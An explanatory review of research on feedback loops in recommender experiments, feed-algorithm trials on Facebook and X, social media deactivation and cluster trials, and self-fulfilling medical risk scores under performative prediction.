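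The method requires random assignment and a reasonably accurate estimate of these probabilities, which the platform gets by training another model to guess each record's group. Si's basic formula also assumes that the treatment changes which videos people see but not how they respond to a given video. If it changes both, the estimate must also account for the response. Even then, the correction removes only the interference that passes through the training data. For example, if video makers noticed that longer videos were getting more views and began making more of them, both groups would still see the change.

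Si ran 100 simulations of a test with 1.28 million users. Pooling the data overestimated the effect on the share of short videos by 1.8 percentage points, and freezing both models overestimated it by 1.1. Weighting was off by 0.2 points and splitting by 0.3, but splitting's results varied nearly four times as much between runs.

Both corrections produced many false alarms, however. Si also ran tests with the same algorithm in both groups, where a standard test should find a difference about 5% of the time. For the share of short videos, the test found one in 4% of runs with pooled data, 45% with weighting and 94% with splitting. A likely reason is that when each group has its own model, a chance difference between the models affects every user, but the standard test treats the users as independent. Even a test with a million users then compares only two models, which is the shortage of replicates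 that Cinelli and colleagues describe. Si leaves better estimates of this uncertainty to future work. Researchers are still proposing new methods, such as *BAFF* (2026), which addresses training-data interference in tests of automated ad bidding.

### Feedback loops in tests on sellers

Feedback loops can also bias tests on sellers, even when no model is being retrained. *Seller-Side Experiments under Interference Induced by Feedback Loops in Two-Sided Platforms* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) studies platforms with pacing algorithms, which spread each seller's advertising budget or sales over time. For example, the algorithm lowers an advert's bids if much of its budget is already spent.

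Zhu and colleagues mainly study a design called counterfactual interleaving, which Facebook, TikTok and Kuaishou use extensively. It deals with the problem that treated sellers can gain at the expense of untreated ones. The platform ranks all the adverts with both the old and the new algorithm, then merges the lists, placing treated adverts where the new algorithm put them and control adverts where the old one put them. In effect, each treated advert competes as if every advert had the treatment. They prove that, in their model, this gives an unbiased estimate of the total effect when there is no feedback loop.

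With pacing, the same design underestimates a positive effect. Suppose the treatment is a better product description, which makes treated products sell faster. The pacing algorithm then lowers their scores, and untreated products move ahead of them. If every product had a better description, pacing would slow them all down, and none would lose its place to an untreated product.

Zhu and colleagues give an example from Tencent, the Chinese technology company. Its advertising system tended to overestimate how well adverts would do, so it multiplied each advert's score by a correction factor, which fell when the advert's past scores had been too high. The factor fluctuated a lot, and Tencent tested a rule that limited its range. The new rule had done better in simulations, but the interleaving test estimated that it reduced advertising spending by 23% (confidence interval 12% to 34%).

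They attribute this result to feedback. Because the new rule corrected scores less, treated adverts built up a larger record of overestimation during the day. When the platform ranked all the adverts by the new rule, the treated ones received lower correction factors than the rest. The average factors were nearly identical in the morning, but by the end of the day the treated adverts' average had fallen clearly below the others'. This is good evidence of interference, though it doesn't establish that the new rule would have helped if Tencent had applied it to every advert.

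A platform can use the same comparison as a general check by scoring treated and control adverts with the same algorithm. Random assignment should make their average scores similar, so a gap that grows during the test shows that the treatment has changed the adverts' histories. A company can use this check to spot an unreliable result, but not to work out the correct one.

### A sleep campaign that increased late-night use

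*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment in which a feedback loop may have reversed the intended effect of a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms. The platform has over 400 million daily users and shows each of them about 400 videos a day. It worked with 28 celebrities to record clips, generally under 30 seconds long, that told viewers it was late and time to sleep.

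The platform's recommender scores each video for each user by predicting behavior such as viewing time, likes and shares. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform added a bonus to the reminders' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. The bonus stopped once a user had received one reminder. Luo and colleagues sampled 100,000 users each from the treatment and control groups, all active on the first day, and followed them until eight weeks after the campaign. About 18% of the treated users received a reminder, compared with 2% of the controls.

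During the campaign, treated users spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than controls, and 2.18% more overall. These averages include the large majority of treated users who never received a reminder. If the campaign affected only users who received a reminder because of it, their night-time use rose by about 93%. The table shows how the difference between the groups changed over time, using weekly totals, which give slightly lower figures for the campaign period.

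| | Campaign week | Week 1 after | Week 4 after | Week 8 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night-time use | +13.8% | +6.9% | +5.0% | +3.6% |
| Overall use | +2.1% | +0.9% | +0.9% | no clear effect |

Luo and colleagues attribute the increase to forced exploration. A recommender that underestimates someone's interest in celebrities rarely shows them celebrity videos, so it gets little evidence that it is wrong. In their model, the platform also changes a user's feed only when it has strong enough evidence for the change.

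Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ideal share of celebrity videos in a user's feed is 50%, the recommender's estimate is 20%, and it changes the feed only if its estimate moves by more than 10 points. In an ordinary week it gets little information, so the estimate moves a fifth of the way to 50%, or 6 points, and the feed stays the same. During the campaign it gets better information, so the estimate moves halfway, or 15 points. Celebrity videos rise to 35% of the feed and stay there after the campaign ends.

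Luo and colleagues infer this retraining from what users saw and watched, without records of the model's updates. Their main evidence is that the feeds of treated users changed and stayed different after the bonus ended. Over the next eight weeks, the share of games videos was 3.9% higher than in the control group, the share of anime was 2.5% higher, and the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower. Categories already common in the feeds of celebrity fans tended to gain the most. But celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6%, which is surprising if the recommender had mainly learned that people wanted to see more celebrities.

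The reminders might instead have acted as adverts for celebrity content. Treated users watched a larger proportion of the videos they were shown in almost every category. If advertising were the reason, the increase should have been largest in categories close to celebrity entertainment, but Luo and colleagues find no clear relationship between the two. They can't fully rule out that the clips made people like the platform more in general, but the campaign had no detectable effect on live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't control.

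They also report that celebrity content increased most for users who had previously seen a moderate amount of it, as their model predicts. This is weak support for the model because the differences between user groups are not statistically significant.

Some users may instead have got into the habit of staying up late, and their feeds changed as a result. The recommender takes the time of day into account, so if games and anime are more popular at 2 a.m. than at noon, people who start using the app at night will see more of both without any change to the model. The result for live streams is evidence against this explanation too, since people who stay up later would probably watch more of those as well. Retraining remains plausible, but it's impossible to tell from the feeds alone whether the recommender or the users changed first. The effect is also remarkably large for a campaign that altered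 about one in 400 of a day's videos, so the experiment is worth repeating.

### What "the effect of the campaign" means

A better test of the mechanism would randomise two things separately: who is eligible for the bonus, and whose data from the campaign week the platform uses for training. The results might look like these invented figures for average minutes of night-time use in the month after the campaign:

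| | Week's data left out of training | Week's data used in training |
|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 20 | 21 |
| Campaign | 19 | 24 |

The campaign reduces night-time use by one minute when the week's data is left out and increases it by three minutes when the data is included. Both are effects of the campaign, but the first reflects whether the reminders persuade people to sleep, while the second reflects what happens when a platform shows them and then trains its recommender as usual. Luo and colleagues' experiment corresponds to the second column, so it is compatible with the reminders having worked as messages. There is a slight hint that they did for some people. Among users who had not been on the app at night in the week before the campaign, night-time use was about 2% lower in the treatment group, though this was only marginally significant.

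Neither column gives the effect of running the campaign for everyone. If treated users' data changed the parts of the recommender that serve all users, the control group's feeds changed too, and comparing the two groups can't detect a change they share. The experiment therefore provides evidence of retraining in the recommender's estimates of individual tastes, but little evidence about the rest of the model. Luo and colleagues argue that any spillover made the groups more alike, so that their figures are conservative. They also expect the spillover to be small, partly because only 10% of users were treated. That reason wouldn't apply to a campaign for everyone, so the total effect of such a campaign remains uncertain.

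The effect also depends on what the recommender has already learned. In the numerical example above, the first campaign raised celebrity videos from 20% to 35% of the feed. An identical second campaign would move the estimate by half of the remaining 15 points, or 7.5 points. That is too little to change the feed, so the second campaign would have no lasting effect. An accurate average from the first campaign could therefore be a poor forecast for the next one.

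It is also unclear how much of the increase is due to the recommender's objective. The platform earns money from engagement and sets the weights in its scoring formula to suit its business goals. If the formula had given less weight to viewing time, the same responses to the same clips might have led to different feeds. The experiment had no group with a different objective, so we can't check this.

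### Estimating effects from a platform's logs

Outside researchers and regulators often can't run experiments on a platform, but they may be able to get records of what it recommended and what people watched. *Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) shows when such records are enough to identify the effect of recommendations on viewing.

It is hard to measure how recommendations affect what people watch, because past viewing influences both. Someone who watched ten hours of football last week will get more football recommendations, but would probably have watched more football than most people anyway. The usual solution is to compare people who have the same history but received different recommendations. If the recommender calculates its choices entirely from that history, no such people exist, which statisticians call a failure of overlap.

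For example, suppose that

hours this week = a × hours last week + b × recommendations last week + shock

and that the platform always makes one recommendation per hour watched. Hours and recommendations are then the same number, and the logs reveal only a + b. If the sum is 0.9, recommendations might have no effect (a = 0.9, b = 0) or a substantial one (a = 0.4, b = 0.5). Both possibilities would produce the same logs, so b is not identified.

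Cheng and colleagues show that the effect can be identified if the platform also uses its own previous recommendations, perhaps to avoid overreacting to recent activity. Suppose the number of football videos it recommends is the average of the hours a user watched this week and the number it recommended last week. Maya and Tom each watch four hours of football this week. Last week, during a tournament that Maya followed, the platform recommended eight football videos to her and four to Tom. It now recommends six to her and four to him. Since they watched the same amount this week, any average difference in next week's viewing between people like Maya and people like Tom measures the effect of the two extra recommendations.

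This comparison depends on several assumptions about how viewing and recommendations change over time:

- Next week's viewing depends only on this week's viewing, this week's recommendations and a random shock, and these influences add together.
- The shocks are independent from week to week. They must also be large and varied enough, in two consecutive weeks, that people with different pasts can end up with the same current viewing.
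- The platform's recommendations respond smoothly to changes in viewing, and the response is strong enough to produce the full range of possible recommendations.
- The rules that govern both users and platform stay the same.

In some systems, shocks in only one week do not identify the effect. One week can be enough if all the relationships are linear, the researcher observes a longer sequence, and the platform responds to viewing in enough different ways. Cheng and colleagues think such shocks arise naturally from news, economic events and new trends.

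The assumptions fail if people have longer memories than the model allows. Maya might still be more interested in football than Tom, but have watched only four hours this week because she was busy. She would then watch more next week whatever the platform did, and the method would attribute the effect of her interest to the recommendations. A trend lasting several weeks causes a similar error, because the shocks are no longer independent.

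The assumptions can also fail on the platform's side. If recommendations depend only on current viewing, Maya and Tom get the same ones and there is no difference to compare. The threshold in Luo and colleagues' model violates the third assumption, because small changes in viewing don't change the feed. A change to the recommender's rule during the study would violate the fourth. The analysis also treats each sequence of observations as independent, but a shared model trained on pooled data makes one user's recommendations depend on what others watched.

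A researcher can allow for longer memories by comparing people with the same history over several weeks, but this requires much more data. In one of Cheng and colleagues' simulations, users' ratings depended on their last three recommendations. With 751 time steps and three steps of history, four or five of about 27 possible histories had no data for the recommendation under study, so the method couldn't give an estimate. Using only one step of history worked surprisingly well for a recommender that kept learning. It gave an estimated rating of 4.74 out of 5, close to the true value of about 4.76, which would be unknown in a real audit.

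The method identifies how a change in recommendations affects viewing one period later. To predict the effect of a permanent change, a researcher must apply the estimated equations repeatedly, and small errors build up. In the football equation, one extra recommendation every week eventually adds b/(1 − a) hours of viewing a week, if the platform doesn't adjust its other recommendations in response. This equals 10b if a is 0.90 and 20b if a is 0.95.

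## Feed experiments on Facebook and X

A platform's logs can show what people watched after a recommendation, but not what they came to believe. Researchers have to survey people to learn that, as they have in several large experiments on the social media feed, the list of posts users see when they open an app. Platforms used to show posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. Most now use an algorithm to pick and order the posts, which may include some from accounts the user doesn't follow.

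*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. The researchers worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, and recruited consenting users, including about 23,000 on Facebook. From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group saw posts in reverse chronological order while the rest kept the usual algorithm.

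Users who were switched to the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts, more posts from moderate sources and fewer uncivil posts. They also saw more posts from untrustworthy sources; the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Yet after three months the two groups did not differ significantly in their political attitudes, including affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one.

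Guess and colleagues concluded that social media algorithms "may not be the root cause" of trends such as rising polarisation. The Niskanen Center's interview with Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, introduces this result alongside similar ones from the same collaboration, in which showing people fewer reshared posts, or fewer posts from like-minded people, also did not change their attitudes. The introduction suggests that "we may not be able to blame the algorithm for our polarization". That claim is about a whole country over many years, whereas the experiment changed some users' feeds for three months.

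### A control group whose feed changed

The experiment compared the chronological feed with Facebook's algorithm, but the algorithm changed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed around the election to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues' paper did not report these changes. The public still doesn't know exactly when most of them took effect or what each one did.

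Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to count how often Facebook users viewed links to over a thousand news sources. From election day, 3 November, the share of views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24%. They argue that a considerable part of the 40.9% difference may therefore be due to the emergency changes, and that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation.

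With the share of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed set at 100, the algorithmic feed averaged 59 over the study, a reduction of 41%. If the emergency changes lowered the algorithm's figure by 24% from 3 November, and so for a little over half of the study, the ordinary algorithm's figure would have been about 68, a reduction of 32%. By this rough calculation, the emergency changes account for about a fifth of the difference between the feeds, and the ordinary algorithm still shows less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed does.

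The calculation combines two papers that measured different things. Bagchi and colleagues counted links to news sites with poor ratings for accuracy, while Guess and colleagues counted every post by users with two or more reports against them. The 24% is also uncertain because it comes from comparing Facebook before and after an election, with no control group. People may have shared different news after the election regardless of the algorithm.

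The chronological feed may have changed too. It shows what a user's friends share, and most of those friends still had the algorithmic feed. If the emergency changes hid dubious stories from those friends, they would have shared fewer of them. Both groups would then have seen less misinformation, and comparing the groups can't reveal a decrease that occurred in both.

The original researchers replied that the emergency changes affect how far their results generalise, not whether they are valid. They are right about the experiment itself. Both groups lived through the same election and were randomly assigned their feeds, so the difference between them is a sound estimate of the effect of a chronological feed compared with whatever ranking system Meta was running that autumn. The researchers had also acknowledged in their paper that the results might have differed under another ranking system.

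But the reply doesn't support the broader conclusion about social media algorithms, which concerns the feed people use in ordinary months. The experiment doesn't identify the effect of that feed unless someone knows what the emergency changes did. Comparing the groups separately before and after 3 November would help measure the effect on what people saw. It would help less with attitudes, because a person's views in December reflect what they have read since September. If Meta's changes made the algorithm less polarising during half of the study, finding no difference between the groups is weaker evidence about the algorithm without those changes.

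Critics also object that Meta knew about the changes but readers did not. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a later contribution to the debate, says that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures, and that this omission raises questions about the reliability of the data. Bagchi and colleagues note that the researchers registered their plans in advance, but platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. A company that knew about a study could improve its feed while the study was running.

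In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, Munger argues that nobody can replicate the experiment, because the platforms it studied no longer exist in the same form. Instagram, for example, moved to a much more algorithmic feed in the summer of 2021 to compete with TikTok. The results, published in 2023, describe a version of the app that people had stopped using two years earlier.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

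In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help. They recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov. About 76% said they already used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% said they used the chronological one. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

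The design contains two experiments. One measures the effect of switching the algorithm on for people who began with the chronological feed. The other, like the Facebook experiment, measures the effect of switching it off for people who began with it.

| | Began chronological, stayed | Began chronological, switched to algorithm | Began with algorithm, stayed | Began with algorithm, switched to chronological |
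|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities (score out of 100) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Found investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| No positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's views in a conservative direction on all three political questions. The three groups who had used the algorithm before or during the study ended up with similar views, and only the people who stayed on the chronological feed differed.

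Switching on raised conservative views by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. If the effect were reversible, switching off should have lowered the index by about the same amount. In a sample three times as large, the estimate was instead an increase of 0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither switch had a detectable effect on affective polarisation or party identification, which agrees with the Facebook result.

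Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to what people did while the algorithm was on. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Posts from news organisations made up 27% of the chronological feed but only 11% of the algorithmic one. The share of posts from political activists was 22% in the chronological feed and 27% in the algorithmic one, and the share of conservative posts was 15% and 17%. People who switched to the algorithm also began to follow more conservative activists.

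Those new accounts matter because a chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows. At the end of the study, the researchers checked what a chronological feed would have shown the people who had switched to the algorithm. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off at that point would have removed its recommendations, but people would still have seen posts from the accounts it had led them to follow.

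Someone who has used the algorithm for years has already built up such a list. Gauthier and colleagues think this helps explain why the Facebook experiment found no political effect, since all its participants had already been using the algorithm. This is plausible, but the two experiments were run on different platforms in different years, and X may simply have promoted more partisan content.

The asymmetry may also arise because people had chosen their initial feeds themselves, even though they were randomly assigned a feed for the study. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were more likely to have a college degree (63% versus 56%) and to use X for news. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics didn't change the results. But people who actively reject a default may also differ in ways surveys don't record, such as how much they want to control what they read, and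 they may react differently to the same posts.

The evidence about followed accounts avoids this problem because it compares people who began with the same feed, but the samples are smaller. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for 2,387 participants, of whom 556 had begun with the chronological feed, and the comparison of feed content rests on the 599 participants who ran the extension at the end. A stronger test would recruit people who have never used the algorithm and randomly assign them to never use it, use it throughout, or use it for seven weeks and then stop. If the people who stopped still resembled those who continued, the cause would have to be their past use of the algorithm rather than their personality.

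The experiment also doesn't show which part of the algorithm affected people's views. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, so ranking posts only for engagement might promote activists as a side effect. A deliberate preference for conservative posts could produce similar feeds. Comparing the two feeds can't separate these explanations, because switching between them changes every feature of the ranking at once.

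*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a 10-day experiment that changed a single feature of the feeds of 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and the researchers' software moved those posts up or down in the existing feed. This changed affective polarisation, which neither switch in Gauthier and colleagues' study had done. The result shows that ranking much the same posts differently can affect how people feel about the other party, but it doesn't reveal what X's algorithm optimises for.

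### Quitting is not the reverse of joining

The X result illustrates a general problem with experiments that remove something people have long used. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, call it hysteresis, meaning that a system's state depends on its past as well as its present conditions. Their example is a language-learning app. If half of its long-term users stop for a week, they will speak about as well as those who continue, but that doesn't mean the app taught them nothing.

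An experiment that removes something only briefly can even get the direction of its long-term effect wrong. Smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and gain weight. A two-week trial would therefore suggest that smoking keeps people calm and prevents weight gain, and it would miss the main benefits of quitting, which take years to appear.

Felton makes the same distinction for teenagers and social media. To learn what social media has done to a 16-year-old who joined at 14, we would compare two years of use with none. A typical trial instead compares two years and three weeks of use with two years of use followed by three weeks without it. If the first two years created a lasting habit of comparing oneself with others, both groups have the habit and the trial doesn't measure that effect.

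A joining trial also needs people who have never used social media, while a quitting trial needs people who already use it. As a platform spreads, people eligible for a joining trial become rarer and less typical. By 2023, X users with chronological feeds were already a minority who had turned down the default algorithmic feed. A platform can avoid this problem by withholding a new feature from a random group at launch, but outside researchers usually begin their studies much later.

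What people give up also matters. Someone who switches to a chronological feed still sees the accounts they follow, while someone who deactivates the app loses those too. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this may be why a 2018 experiment found that leaving Facebook reduced polarisation. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to another Facebook experiment in which leaving increased hostility towards other groups.

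Leaving Facebook or Instagram had small measured effects on emotional wellbeing. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found that people who left Facebook for the six weeks before the 2020 election improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of emotional state, compared with 0.041 for Instagram.

Researchers have now applied this design to AI. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports a trial that recruited 625 people and paid those in the treatment group an extra $80 if they stopped using AI. The sample was large enough to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. Reliably detecting an effect as small as the one found for Facebook would take about 25 times as many people. Like the social media trials, this trial measures only the direct effect.

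### What both groups have in common

A joining trial of the right length would still miss part of the effect if it assigned people one at a time. Suppose that when a platform moves everyone from chronological to algorithmic feeds, a typical user sees 10 more angry posts in every 100:

- Four appear because the algorithm moves them up that user's own feed.
- Three come from friends, who pass on angry posts that the algorithm showed them.
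- Three come from newspapers and influencers, who write angrier posts because those now get more readers.

If a researcher puts one user back on a chronological feed, only the first four posts disappear. In the terms of the freelancer example, b is 4 and g is 6. The treatment and control groups both receive the other six posts, so no analysis of the difference between the groups can detect them.

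Even if participants don't know each other, the algorithm can still affect them through friends outside the trial who use it. Felton points out that choosing such participants stops them from affecting one another, so the trial can satisfy the usual no-interference assumption within its sample. Norms also reach participants with either feed. If people come to regard insulting the other party as normal, someone with a chronological feed will still hear the insults at work.

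There is some evidence that content producers adapt. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite research that found a 23% rise in incivility among US politicians on Twitter and attributed it partly to the approval uncivil tweets received. Felton suggests that news outlets may publish more negative stories because people share them more. But institutions can also adapt in helpful ways. Widespread social media use may put pressure on companies to remove harmful posts, or it may create demand for apps that limit screen time. So the size of g is unknown, and its sign may differ between outcomes.

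People who quit social media alone miss out on social life, so a mental health trial could find that quitting has little benefit or even does harm. Yet everyone might be better off if the whole group quit. Felton cites work by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues as compelling evidence that such traps exist.

### Whether individual trials are the wrong tool

Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude that trials of individual users are ill-suited to questions about society as a whole. They compare such trials to a power-grid experiment in which researchers create surges in demand at randomly chosen substations to see whether surges cause blackouts. If the researchers choose only a few substations, the rest of the grid compensates and the lights stay on everywhere. If they choose many, the whole grid fails, including the substations in the control group. In both cases, treated and untreated substations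 have the same outcome, so surges appear harmless.

The researchers who ran the experiments with Meta listed several of these problems as limitations, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues consider them fundamental barriers to causal inference. They think the estimates could be wrong even about the direction of an effect on society, with no simple way to correct them afterwards. They also think the net effect of social media is the wrong thing to study, because few governments could abolish social media even if they wanted to. They would prefer tests of specific changes, such as ranking hostile posts lower, together with observational studies and models of how people influence one another.

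The best defence of individual trials is that many decisions are individual. A teenager deciding whether to leave Instagram usually has to assume that her friends will stay, and a parent deciding whether to let a child join usually has to assume the same about the child's friends. Felton argues that the existing trials are valuable for these decisions. b is the right quantity for such decisions, and a trial that included g would give the wrong answer. Felton also writes that randomised trials offer guarantees that observational studies can't match, and does not want fewer trials.

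The alternatives to trials also have serious problems. Many observational studies compare places that got internet access or social media earlier with places that got them later. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if the timing was close to random, and that the differences between places vanish once everyone is online. They answer that each method depends on different assumptions, so agreement between methods is reassuring. This is a reasonable argument for adding other evidence to trials, but it doesn't justify setting trials aside.

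Trials that assign users individually can also rule out some theories. If an algorithm polarised each user directly, within weeks, and the effect wore off as soon as they stopped using it, the Facebook experiment should have found a difference. Its null result doesn't rule out effects that are slower, that persist after people stop using the algorithm, or that spread through friends or publishers. The X experiment detected a change in opinions after only seven weeks, so assigning people individually doesn't guarantee a null result.

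Bak-Coleman and colleagues themselves describe a case where trials were useful as one part of a larger study. Trials found that fact-checks written by users, such as X's "community notes", make individual users share misleading posts less. Researchers put this reduction into a model of how posts spread, fitted to data from the 2020 election. The model predicted that the notes would barely change how much misinformation people saw, because influential accounts spread it widely before a note appears. Later observational work found that the notes were indeed too slow to reduce engagement significantly.

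The power grid example is a convincing warning about null results, because it shows that two groups can look identical even when the total effect is large. But it isn't evidence that polarisation has a tipping point as a grid does, and the two groups would also look identical if the total effect were close to zero. People who cite the Facebook experiment to show that algorithms are harmless to society need other evidence, and so do people who dismiss it to argue that algorithms are harmful.

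CSMaP's *Testing the casual impact of social media reduction around the globe* describes an experiment in 23 countries with a planned sample of over 8,000 people, who will reduce their social media use for two weeks. This should show whether the effect of cutting back varies with a country's income, inequality or strength of democracy. But it will measure only what happens to people who cut back while those around them don't.

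### Randomising households and schools

Felton argues that cluster-randomised trials would provide some of the strongest evidence about large-scale effects. In the ideal version, researchers would encourage every pupil in some schools to stay off social media for years, starting before any of them had joined, and leave other schools alone. This would measure the effects of a whole group staying off for years without ever joining, which can differ from the effects of one person quitting for a few weeks.

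Felton cites an unpublished 2026 trial by Nicholas Kuipers, Deni Irvani and Saiful Mujani as evidence that scale matters, and says its results suggest that larger interventions have larger effects per person. The trial appears to be the Indonesian study in *Media sosial berdampak buruk terhadap kesehatan mental* (2026) ("Social media harms mental health"), a report by SMRC, a polling company that worked with Princeton University. The study covered adults in 30 provincial capitals who used social media daily or almost daily.

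*Survey Reveals Impact of Social Media on Mental Health* (Yaputra, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly divided 1,502 people into three groups. They asked the first group to stop using social media for a month, and the second to stop together with everyone else in their household. The third carried on as usual. Yaputra reports that mental health improved in both groups that stopped, compared with the third, but gives no effect sizes.

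The important comparison, between the first two groups, is hard to interpret. According to Felton, only about a third of the other household members complied, so the trial may understate the benefit of everyone quitting together. The difference could also arise simply because people find it easier to keep a promise to quit when their family has made the same promise. They would then benefit more because they used social media less, even if their relatives' use had no direct effect on them.

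A household also contains only a few of the people who influence a user. A teenager's classmates mostly live elsewhere, which is why Felton's ideal trial uses schools. But pupils also have friends at other schools, some drop out of the study, and many ignore the request to quit. When compliance is low and there is spillover, researchers can put bounds on the effect among those who comply but can't determine its exact value. A trial of schools also can't capture how news outlets respond, because that would require much of a country's population to quit.

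A cluster trial of a feed algorithm would be even harder to arrange. Researchers can pay individuals to change a setting, as Gauthier and colleagues did, but in practice only the platform can change the feed for a whole city. Even then, users would have friends elsewhere, and a national newspaper wouldn't rewrite its headlines for one city. Changing the feed for a whole country might affect its newspapers, but there would be very few countries to compare.

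Governments and schools are already making large changes, including school phone bans and national age limits for social media. Felton sees these as opportunities to study scale, though studying them requires strong assumptions that are most credible over short periods. Pupils can use their phones after school, and an age limit of 16 doesn't stop older teenagers from affecting younger ones. Such studies can still test Felton's argument. If scale matters, they should find larger effects per person than comparable studies of individuals.

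## Medical risk scores and search rankings that change what they predict

Suppose a hospital treats everyone who has a certain cancer. In group A, whose tumours grow fast, 40% of patients survive six months with the treatment, and 10% would survive without it. In group B, 80% survive either way. The hospital trains a risk score on its records, and the score correctly predicts 40% survival for group A and 80% for group B. Because the treatment has severe side effects, the doctors reserve it for patients whose predicted survival is above 50%, so they stop treating group A.

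| | Before the score | After the score |
|---|---|---|
| Survival in group A | 40% | 10% |
| Survival in group B | 80% | 80% |
| Gap between the groups | 40 points | 70 points |
| AUC of the score | 0.71 | 0.85 |

The AUC is a common measure of how well a score separates two kinds of patient. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. If the groups are equally large, the AUC rises from 0.71 to 0.85. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the score was working better, even though 30 more of every 100 patients in group A were dying.

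### Accuracy after deployment

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a similar case involving radiotherapy for patients near the end of life. Fast-growing tumours shorten survival, but they also respond better to radiation. A hospital that reserves radiotherapy for patients with a good outlook therefore gives it to those who benefit least.

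The mathematical results cover a simple setting with two groups of patients and one treatment, which doctors previously gave to everyone or to no one. If the treatment helps both groups and doctors start reserving it for patients with good predicted survival, the score's AUC always rises, whether or not the score was accurate on the old records.

A rising AUC isn't proof of harm either. If the hospital had previously treated nobody, treating the patients with the better outlook would widen the gap by raising their survival. AUC can also fall because a treatment works. Suppose a score predicts heart attacks in 30% of one group and 10% of another, and doctors give the first group a drug that lowers its rate to 20%. The score now separates the groups less well, but if the hospital withdrew it for poor performance, more people would have heart attacks.

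To interpret a change in the AUC, one therefore has to know what doctors did before and how they use the score:

| Doctors now treat | Doctors used to treat | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

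Another common check is calibration, meaning that predicted and actual frequencies match. It would reveal a change in the cancer example, where the score predicts 40% survival for group A and only 10% survive. But a beneficial score can also fail this check, as the heart attack example shows. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a score calibrated both before and after deployment has had no effect on survival in either group. Either the doctors treated the same patients as before, or they changed the treatment only where it made no difference.

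These results come from proofs and simulations, not from patients' records. In some simulations, harmful scores raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme assumptions about the treatment. The table above is hard to apply directly, however, because real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, and real scores use many patient characteristics. Doctors do use some scores in this way, such as those for small cell lung cancer, which are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from futile treatment. The paper doesn't show that any of these scores has harmed patients.

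van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise American and European regulators for guidance on monitoring medical AI that focuses mostly on predictive performance. They argue for tracking treatment decisions and patients' outcomes. Even then, a comparison of survival before and after deployment can mislead if other policies changed at the same time. They recommend a cluster-randomised trial in which some doctors get the score and others don't. In the cancer example, average survival would be 45% among patients whose doctors had the score and 60% among the rest.

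### Stable and optimal models

When a score loses its calibration, the usual response is to retrain it on recent data. The hospital's new score would predict 10% survival for group A, the doctors would still not treat those patients, and 10% would survive. The score would be calibrated, its AUC would be 0.85, and retraining it again would change nothing.

Machine learning theory usually assumes that data come from a fixed distribution D. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) replaces D with D(θ), the distribution that results when people use a model with parameters θ. Each θ therefore has its own potential outcomes, and an organisation observes them only for the models it has deployed. The paper calls a model performatively stable if it has the lowest expected loss on the distribution that its own use produces.

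A model's performative risk is its average error on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = average of loss(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is a data point, such as one patient's characteristics and outcome. The parameters θ appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the data. An optimal model has the lowest possible PR(θ). A stable model has the lowest error on the data it produces when those data are held fixed, so retraining on them returns the same model.

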